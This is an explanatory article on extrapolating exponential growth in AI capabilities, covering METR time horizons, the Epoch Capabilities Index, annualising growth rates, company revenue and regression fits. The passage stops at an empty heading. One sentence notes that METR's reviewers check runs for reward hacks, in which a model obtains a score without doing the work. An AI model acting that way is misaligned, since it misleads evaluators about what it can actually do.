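# Extrapolating exponential growth in AI capabilities

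## Exponential growth and how AI capability is measured

Extrapolation is one of the main ways to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster measures how fast some capability has grown, assumes it will keep growing at the same rate, and calculates what level it will reach in one year or five. If the growth is exponential, the projected values quickly become very large.

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When she made her forecast for the end of 2026, the leading model on a well-known test was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Since 2019, the length of tasks that leading models could complete at that success rate had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Two doublings would give 20 hours, so the trend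 implied somewhat less than that by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that recent growth had been faster and raised her median guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.6, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated score of about 12 hours. More than one of the two doublings expected for the year had happened by February. In November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, put recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. That is close to the top of Cotra's range, though the testers had changed their set of tasks in the meantime.

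Projections further into the future give much larger numbers. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* extends the trend to month-long tasks by mid-2027. The credibility of such a figure depends partly on what the hours measure and partly on what a claim of exponential growth implies.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period of time. A savings account that pays 5% a year grows exponentially, because each year multiplies the balance by 1.05. A jar that receives £100 a year grows linearly, because each year adds the same amount, whatever the jar already holds. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". A town whose population rises by 1% a year is growing exponentially, but takes about 70 years to double.

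The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. If a quantity starts at x₀ and has a doubling time T, its size after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the starting value is five hours and the doubling time is six months, the formula gives 20 hours after one year and 80 after two. After five years, or ten doublings, it gives 5,120 hours, which is about two and a half years of full-time work. The last doubling adds 2,560 hours, as much as the starting value and the nine earlier doublings put together, which is why a projection can look modest for several years and then absurd.

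Any growing quantity has a doubling time over some period, but the doubling time stays constant only if the growth is exponential. The formula works only when the doubling time is constant.

Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula shows what happens to the curve:

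log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

The right-hand side is a constant plus a multiple of t, so its graph is a straight line. The slope is 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the points bend upwards, the doubling time is shrinking, and if they bend downwards, it is lengthening. Most arguments about whether AI progress is "on trend" are about whether a few recent points lie on such a line.

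### METR's time horizon

The hours in Cotra's forecast come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. According to a profile in The Indian Express, METR wanted to measure how long a task an AI agent could handle before it got stuck, which exam-style scores did not provide. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor. METR's measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

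METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how its staff measure time horizons. They begin with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a computer can check. The tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. According to a reader's review of METR's original paper, published on emptysqua.re, participants earned extra for speed or success, and they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. This mean averages on a logarithmic scale, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours, not two and a half. Where METR has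 no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

The model attempts the same tasks, six times each, inside a program that gives it tools and manages its steps. METR's reviewers check the runs for reward hacks, in which a model obtains the score without doing the work. The result is a list of successes and failures, each paired with the time the task takes a human.

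Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the list. This is a smooth curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. If L is the length of a task, the predicted probability of success is

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

where H and b are the two numbers that the fitting procedure adjusts until the curve matches the results as well as it can. When L equals H, the fraction is exactly one half, so H is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% time horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for L, which gives H × 4^(−1/b). (Forecasters also use the logistic curve for growth over time that levels off at a ceiling. That is a separate use of the same formula.)

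The 50% and 80% figures can differ widely. For Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's older task set, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a b of about 0.58, which puts success at roughly 71% on one-hour tasks and at 99% only on tasks of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure is not a reliable measurement, but it shows why METR publishes no 99% figure. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result.

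People misread the time horizon in several ways. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans, so the horizon isn't how long an agent can run by itself. Models also fail some tasks well below their horizon and solve others well above it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve-fitting correctly, but its shorthand for the horizon, "the longest task that the model can complete", is therefore wrong. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older task set. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Finally, a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at once.

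METR measures how long tasks take professionals who are new to the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project would often need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon represents less work than an experienced employee does in a day.

### The measured series

METR has revised its estimates more than once. In January 2026 it moved to a larger task suite, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% (METR, 2026). On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. According to Metavert, this correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The table marks the values that predate it.

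| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Before or after the March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | After |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5.3 hours | Before |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours | After |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | After |
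| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | After |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | After, with longer tasks added |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of about 200, a little under eight doublings, in 35 months. The correction is small compared with that growth, but neither it nor the ordinary uncertainty of the measurement is small compared with the gap between neighbouring models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. That interval spans nearly four doublings, while the step up from GPT-5.2 is only one. So Opus 4.6 is very probably better than its predecessors, but its measured horizon is weak evidence of whether progress has sped up.

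The last two rows need more caution. The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was then using. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is second-hand, taken from Faisal's article, and traces back to METR's update of 20 November 2026. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and that growth on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

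Time horizons are shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview at about 4 hours at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%. Without the success rate, a reader can't tell which time horizon is meant.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon covers a narrow range of work. For a broader measure, forecasters often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, is useful only for a while, because it can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or all score near 100%. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6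 Sol. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released.

The ratio of two ECI scores has no meaning because the zero of the scale is a convention. A model with a score of 166 isn't twice as capable as one with 83, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Epoch could add 100 to every score without changing the order of the models or the gaps between them, but 166 and 83 would become 266 and 183, and their ratio would drop from 2 to about 1.45. Statements that depend on the ratio, such as "the ECI grew by 9% this year", are therefore meaningless, but growth can be meaningfully reported in points per year. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 14 points per year on Epoch's estimate, from late 2024, and 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, from August 2025.

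Steady growth of 14 ECI points a year is a straight line on an ordinary axis, yet people cite it as evidence of exponential progress. Naam reports a rule of thumb that connects the two. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or growth of about 7x a year in the horizon, and 16.4 points means nearly 10x. The ECI then behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon. The exponential growth is in the horizon and is inferred from this conversion. The index alone can't show whether capability has grown exponentially, because it has no natural unit in which to count multiples.

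High scores on either measure don't show how well a model does ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Naam compares the benchmark figures with data from inside AI companies. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. Estimates based on the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined, since company researchers know the projects they work on and METR's contractors don't. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given models different work as the models improved, which complicates the comparison. Even so, an extrapolated time horizon only forecasts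 performance on tasks like METR's, and a forecast about work in general needs further argument.

### Three claims inside one forecast

Someone who projects a doubling time forward, and expects AI research to keep the growth going, is making three claims:

- AI capability has grown exponentially so far.
- It will go on growing exponentially.
- AI's help with AI research will sustain that growth.

One can test whether a particular measure has grown exponentially by checking how closely its past data points follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon data follow such a line well. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit the data much better than a linear one.

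To conclude from a good fit that exponential growth will continue, one also needs some reason to think that whatever produced the growth will persist. Moore's Law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip keeps doubling, held for more than 50 years, but many other exponential trends have not lasted. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told The Indian Express that she wasn't sure how long the trend in AI capabilities would last. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts for the sake of argument that METR made its graph carefully, but denies that anyone knows the curve will keep going.

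In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the causal mechanism behind recursive self-improvement (RSI). A company hands part of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does a larger share of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Exponential growth could continue without this process if companies kept increasing their spending on chips and researchers. It could also stop despite it if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the AI's help. Evidence that AI speeds up research today is therefore not enough to show that exponential growth will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full RSI perhaps less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

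His extrapolation starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material before publication, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the reasoning for attributing the acceleration to AI.

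## Converting growth rates between days, months and years

Reports on AI give growth rates per day, month, quarter or year, and the choice of period changes how large the growth sounds. In January 2026, METR fitted trend lines to its time horizon data and obtained doubling times of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Those are daily growth rates of 0.78% and 0.35%, which sound small, but over a year they multiply the time horizon by 17 and 3.6.

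### The conversion formulas

A quantity that doubles every T days doubles 365/T times in a year, so its yearly growth factor is

yearly factor = 2^(365/T)

A quantity that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each day. Subtracting one from a growth factor gives the percentage increase, so a factor of 1.0078 is growth of 0.78%.

Suppose instead that the quantity grows by a fraction m each month, where m is 0.10 for 10%. Each month multiplies it by 1 + m, so

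yearly factor = (1 + m)^12

People often multiply the monthly rate by 12 instead. That would turn 10% a month into 120% a year, and £100 into £220. But the second month's 10% applies to £110, so it adds £11, and by the twelfth month the increase is £28.53. The year ends at £313.84, growth of 214%. Multiplying by 12 counts only the growth on the original £100. The error is small at 1% a month, where the two methods give 12% and 12.7%, but large at 27% a month (an 89-day doubling time), where multiplying by 12 gives a yearly factor of 4.2x and compounding gives 17x.

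Multiplication does work for a different kind of rate. The continuous growth rate is

r = ln 2 / T

where ln is the natural logarithm, the logarithm to base e (about 2.718). After a time t the quantity has grown by a factor of e^(rt). With a doubling time of 89 days, r is 0.00779 per day. Multiplying by 365 gives 2.84 per year, and e^2.84 is about 17, as before. The last step is easy to forget, and a reader who takes 2.84 to mean growth of 284% a year will be far too low, because a factor of 17 is an increase of about 1,600%.

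The table applies the formulas to three of METR's estimates, taking a month as a twelfth of a year. The 131-day figure is for models released since 2023.

| Doubling time | Growth per day | Growth per month | Doublings per year | Continuous rate per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.78% | 27% | 4.1 | 2.84 | 17x |
| 131 days | 0.53% | 17% | 2.8 | 1.93 | 6.9x |
| 196 days | 0.35% | 11% | 1.9 | 1.29 | 3.6x |

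The daily rates in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.2, and the yearly growth multiples differ by a factor of 4.7. After two years, the growth is 294x in one case and 13x in the other.

### Why annualising magnifies errors

To annualise growth is to state what it would come to over a year if it continued. Suppose someone measures growth by a factor g over d days. A year contains n = 365/d such periods, so the annualised factor is g^n. Now suppose the measured factor is too high by a fraction e. The calculation becomes

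(g × (1 + e))^n = g^n × (1 + e)^n

Any error in the measured growth factor g is raised to the same power as g. If g is 5% too high, the yearly factor is 22% too high when g is measured over a quarter, 80% too high when it is measured over a month, and almost 13 times the true value when it is measured over a week.

Converting growth over a short period to an annual rate magnifies the uncertainty in the measurements. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. By the release dates in Epoch AI's data, the model came out 56 days after GPT-5.2, whose time horizon was about six hours. One doubling in 56 days is equivalent to growth of 92x a year. If Opus 4.6's time horizon were 5 hours, the annualised factor would be 0.3x, and if it were 66 hours, the factor would be about six million.

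The same interval adds much less uncertainty to the annual growth rate when the models are further apart in time. Opus 4.6 came out 1,059 days after GPT-4, so the exponent n is about 0.34, and annualising shrinks the error. The central estimate is 6.3x a year, with an interval of 4.6x to 11x. Both calculations treat the earlier model's time horizon as exact, so the true ranges are wider.

Even when the measurement is perfect, an annualised growth factor calculated from one month of data describes only that month's growth rate. Using it to forecast the year assumes that growth will continue at a similar rate for the next eleven months.

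### Anthropic's 80x quarter

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a developer conference that growth had overwhelmed the company's supply of computing power. According to VentureBeat, he said that Anthropic had tried to plan for growth of 10x a year and had seen 80x. In the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, he qualifies the 80x figure with "if you were to annualize it", because the data covered only one quarter.

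A year has four quarters, so growth over the quarter was the fourth root of 80, or almost exactly 3. Revenue and usage had tripled in three months, doubling every 58 days. The planned 10x a year is 1.78x a quarter, so at the end of March Anthropic faced about 1.7 times the demand in its plan. Comparing the annualised rates of 80x and 10x makes the gap look like eight times. Demand 1.7 times the plan is enough to explain a shortage of computing power, but it is a much more ordinary planning error than an eightfold one.

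Some news coverage did not make clear that the 80-fold growth was an annualised rate. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) left this out of its headline but reported it correctly in the text. Growth of 80-fold every quarter would be about 41 million-fold in a year. Digital Today wrote that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold from a year earlier. That would be an observed result over twelve months, which is much stronger evidence of sustained growth than one good quarter.

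Growth seems to have slowed since. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears US$50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report in The Standard, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in July and cites sources who expected $100 billion by the end of the year. Revenue would then grow by a factor of 1.54 in about five months, or 2.8x a year. At 80x a year, it would have grown from $65 billion to about $400 billion in the same five months. The $100 billion is an expectation, though, and Anthropic's plan for the first quarter had turned out too low.

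### Agent spending at OpenAI

Annualising a single month's growth gives much stranger results. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, up 62% from September. (OpenAI values the usage at the list prices outside customers pay, so this isn't money the company spent.) Growth of 62% a month compounds to 1.62^12, or about 330x, over a year. For researchers at the 90th percentile, usage reached $23,000 a day, up 105%, which annualises to about 5,500x.

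If the median grew by 330x in a year, it would reach about $780,000 a day by the following October, or more than $280 million a year for one researcher, a level nobody at OpenAI has predicted.

The 330x figure is also sensitive to rounding. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September median as $1,500. A rise from $1,500 to $2,400 is 60%, and 60% a month annualises to 280x, presumably differing from 330x because of rounding. Given only the two dollar figures, each rounded to the nearest hundred, the yearly factor could be anywhere from about 150x to 540x.

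When the starting value is small, a small change in it can greatly alter the annualised growth factor, as earlier data show. In its first report, published in September, OpenAI (2026) put the median at more than $600 a day by mid-August. The investor Tunguz, reading from OpenAI's chart, gives $14 a day for late March. That is roughly 43-fold growth in under five months, or about 17,000x annualised. If the March figure had been $28 instead of $14, a small difference next to $600, the annualised factor would have been about 2,800x, roughly a sixth as large.

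If the two reports measured usage in the same way, these figures also imply that growth had slowed by the autumn. The median rose by an average of about 2.2x a month from late March to mid-August, compared with 1.62x from September to October, which annualises to 330x.

### OpenAI's revenue and the size of the world economy

"Annualised revenue" and "annualised growth" are calculated differently. Companies often calculate annualised revenue by multiplying one month's sales by 12, as The Standard's report explains. This works because sales of $4 billion every month add up to $48 billion in a year. Growth compounds, so annualising it means raising the monthly growth factor to the twelfth power. Annualised revenue also assumes that sales stay flat, so a fast-growing company should bring in more than that over the next twelve months.

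OpenAI's revenue in 2026 shows how far bad inputs can throw off a projection. In August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026), Bloomberg reported annualised revenue of more than $40 billion. At the end of September, 47 days later, Axios reported almost $70 billion. Growing from 40 to 70 is a factor of 1.75 in 47 days, which is 1.75^(365/47), or about 77x, a year. At that rate, if world output stayed at roughly $120 trillion a year, OpenAI's revenue would pass it in June 2028.

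However, the 47 days separate two news stories, not two measurements. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), the Axios story itself, reports growth of more than 70% since the third quarter began on 1 July. Growth of 1.7x in about three months is 8.4x a year. It also implies about $41 billion at the start of July, so the figure in the August story was probably already some weeks old. Correcting the dates alone reduces the annualised growth from 77x to 8.4x and delays the crossing of world output until spring 2030.

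The $70 billion figure was also wrong, or at least measured something else. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the figure at $50 billion. The two figures count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method so investors could compare the two companies.

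Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* describes a different mistake. According to the article, investors had estimated $40 billion for August, learned that revenue had grown by about 70%, and increased their estimate by that percentage to get roughly $70 billion. If the 70% ran from July, they counted some of the growth twice. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, relaying the Financial Times, traces the August figure to the same attempt to match Anthropic's accounting, so replacing $70 billion with $50 billion still wouldn't give a figure comparable to the $40 billion.

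The Reuters report has a better pair of figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion at the start of 2026 and almost $50 billion in September. Assuming both figures follow OpenAI's own accounting, revenue grew 2.5x in about nine months, or 3.4x a year.

| Figures used | Measured growth | Annualised | Revenue passes $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion to $70 billion, by date of news story | 1.75x in 47 days | 77x | June 2028 |
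| Growth since the start of July | 1.7x in three months | 8.4x | Spring 2030 |
| $20 billion to $50 billion, since the start of the year | 2.5x in nine months | 3.4x | Early 2033 |

The dates in the last column aren't forecasts, since OpenAI's growth would have to slow long before its sales approached the size of the world economy. But they show how much the extrapolation depends on the choice of figures.

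The 8.4x may still describe the summer fairly. OpenAI reported revenue of $6.7 billion for the second quarter, or about $27 billion a year. Reaching almost $50 billion by September requires growth of more than 80%, so the company probably did grow faster in those months than its average for the year. Growth has been steadier over the longer period. Reuters gives annualised revenue of $6 billion for 2024 and $20 billion at the start of 2026, which is 3.3x, very close to the 3.4x since.

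The growth rate of several companies' combined revenue can rise even if no single company's growth speeds up, because the faster-growing companies become a larger share of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and 8x annualised in the part of 2026 he had data for. He points out that OpenAI had been growing at 3–4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x, while Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

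Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5x a year, and another starts with 10 and grows 10x. Their combined revenue grows 4.2x in the first year, from 100 to 415, then 5.1x in the second, to about 2,100, and 6.6x in the third. The combined growth rate will keep rising towards 10x a year as long as each company's rate stays constant, so faster growth in the total doesn't by itself show that any company's growth has accelerated.

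### From index points to doublings

Growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index needs a different conversion. By the rule of thumb of five ECI points to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, a gain of P points a year gives

yearly factor in the time horizon = 2^(P/5)

Growth of 15 points a year is a factor of 2^3, or 8x, per year. METR estimated that growth in Anthropic's version of the index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Multiplying 15 points by 1.9 gives 28.5 points a year, which is a factor of 2^5.7, or about 50x.

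Growth that is 1.9 times as fast fits 1.9 years of the old growth into one year, so a yearly factor of 8x becomes 8^1.9, or about 50x, rather than 1.9 times 8x, or about 15x. The uncertainty in the 1.9 also goes into the exponent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which converts to a range of 23x to about 340x a year. Using Epoch AI's starting rate of 14 points a year instead of 15 lowers the 50x to 40x.

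All of this depends on the five-point rule, which has little evidence behind it. Epoch AI describes the rule as a rough correspondence that seemed to hold when the index was launched, and warns that other quantities need not rise linearly just because the ECI does. One can test the rule by comparing Epoch's scores for four models with METR's 50% time horizons.

| Step | ECI points gained | Doublings of the 50% time horizon | Points per doubling |
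|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 16.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The first step fits the rule well, but the later ones take fewer points per doubling. The average over the whole period is about 3.7 points per doubling, at which 15 points a year would mean 16x rather than 8x. At the last step's 2.8 points per doubling, it would mean about 41x.

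Given the interval for Opus 4.6, the figure in the last row could be anywhere from about 1.2 to nearly 10 points per doubling. The table also uses 50% time horizons, while Naam states the rule for 80% horizons. The two horizons double together only if METR's success curve is equally steep for each model. So the table doesn't refute the rule, but it shows that a conversion to 8x could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

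*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting, fitted a straight line between Anthropic's index and the logarithm of the time horizon, and used it to predict results for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had not yet measured. The line fitted earlier models' 50% time horizons almost perfectly, and predicted 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR couldn't have confirmed the first number, since the longest task in its suite at the time was 30 hours. The second was within range, and Naam puts the 80% time horizon at about 4 hours. The prediction was therefore too high by a little under half a doubling, which is respectable for one model ahead. Converting 28.5 points a year into 50x assumes the rule holds over more than five further doublings.

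One can also convert a gap between two levels into time. If one quantity is k times another, and the smaller doubles every T days, the smaller takes T × log₂ k days to reach the larger one's current level. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. The 41-fold gap at Google between index-based estimates and real research tasks is 5.4 doublings, which take about 16 months with an 89-day doubling time, or nearly three years with a 196-day one.

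This makes the gap look like a modest delay, but only if performance on real work doubles as fast as performance on the benchmark. Naam argues that it doesn't. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If Naam is right, the delay grows over time.

### Exponential growth bias

The mistakes described so far mostly make growth look too large. When people estimate compounding by intuition, however, they tend to underestimate it, an error psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias.

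In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants the start of a rapidly growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. One series, described as an index of pollution, ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index would be about 22,000. Someone who takes the latest yearly increase, 93, and adds it five times gets only 613.

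Most participants guessed far too low. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. The underestimates got worse as the growth rate rose. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't improve their answers, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found the same tendency in people's judgements about borrowing and saving. They used American household surveys that asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture in twelve monthly instalments. Respondents said how much they would expect to repay in total and what interest rate that implied. If the total is $1,200, the tempting answer is 20%. But the buyer pays back $100 every month and so owes the full $1,000 only at the start. The true annual rate is about 35%. (Even that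 is a monthly rate of 2.9% multiplied by 12, as lenders conventionally state it. With compounding it is 41%.)

People generally underestimated the rate. Those who underestimated it most also borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman accounted for other differences between households. This is a correlation in survey data, so it can't prove that underestimating the rate caused the borrowing, but it suggests that people make this mistake outside laboratory puzzles too.

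The tendency to underestimate compounding could lead someone to dismiss a correct calculation about AI. Growth of 0.78% a day sounds negligible, but it compounds to 17x a year, which sounds absurd. However, Wagenaar and Sagaria built their series to grow at a constant rate, so people only had to work out where it led. Whether AI capabilities grow at a constant rate is disputed, and evidence that people underestimate compounding doesn't help settle that.

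## Fitting a doubling time and projecting it forward

METR plots models' time horizons on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Extending the line past the newest model gives a forecast. People who apply this method to the same data can forecast dates more than a year apart, mostly because they start the line in different years.

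### The regression

Let yᵢ be the logarithm to base 2 of model i's time horizon, and dᵢ its release date, counted in days. The line is

yᵢ = a + b × dᵢ + eᵢ

where a sets the height of the line, b is its slope, and eᵢ is the residual, the vertical distance from the point to the line. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. The slope is then

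b = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²

where d̄ and ȳ are averages. The slope is in doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. A model released far from the average date has a large dᵢ − d̄, so the oldest and newest models influence the slope most. The newest model is usually also the one METR can measure least precisely.

METR estimates time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 40 for o1, 214 for GPT-5, 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, 360 for GPT-5.2 and 720 for Claude Opus 4.6. A least-squares fit to these six estimates gives a doubling time of 143 days, or 110 days without GPT-4.

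Both lines have an R² of 0.98, meaning each accounts for 98% of the variation in y. Any quantity that has grown 200-fold with a scatter of much less than a factor of two will have a high R². The high value shows that a straight line describes these points well, but it doesn't help in choosing between doubling times of 143 and 110 days, and it contains no information about models that don't exist yet.

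A shorter period also makes the slope more sensitive to a single measurement. If Opus 4.6's true time horizon were 6 hours rather than 12, which is well within its confidence interval, the doubling time for all six models would rise from 143 days to 151. Excluding GPT-4, the doubling time for the remaining five would rise from 110 days to 128.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It draws tasks at random from the suite, leaving some out and counting others more than once, then recalculates the time horizons and repeats this many times. For models released since 2023, the resulting 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, or growth of between 10.6x and 4.8x a year. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR included, but not for a change of pace after the last data point.

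### Which years to include

METR published doubling times for three starting years, on both its older task suite and the larger one it adopted in January 2026. The table gives them in days, with 95% confidence intervals where METR reported them.

| Models released since | Older suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

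The 89-day figure gives the most dramatic projections, and METR reported no interval for it.

The two columns cover mostly the same models, so most of the difference comes from the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models, which made the line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

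Later data have barely changed these figures. Poleg, who charts METR's results file on his website, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, based on 26 models and data up to April 2026.

Starting the fit in 2019 helps because the time horizon has since grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in any one model's time horizon has little effect on the fit. But the long fit is a good guide only if the same process drove growth throughout, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in December 2024, and AI companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. If that raised the growth rate, including data from 2019 to 2023 will make the estimate of the current rate too low.

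The same explanation could mean that the fast pace won't last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post on the January update, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small budget many times, but not for long once that budget is a large part of its total computing spending.

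Choosing the starting year after seeing the chart can also exaggerate growth. If growth varies at random, someone who starts the line where the points begin to steepen will find a faster trend even when the underlying pace hasn't changed. In its original paper, from March 2025, METR suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had only about six data points. The models released since then are a fairer test because nobody had seen their results at the time. The time horizon doubled about every 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was about one hour, and Opus 4.6 a year later. That is much closer to the fast estimate than to the slow one, so the apparent speed-up wasn't just due to picking a convenient year.

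### Three projections from 12 hours

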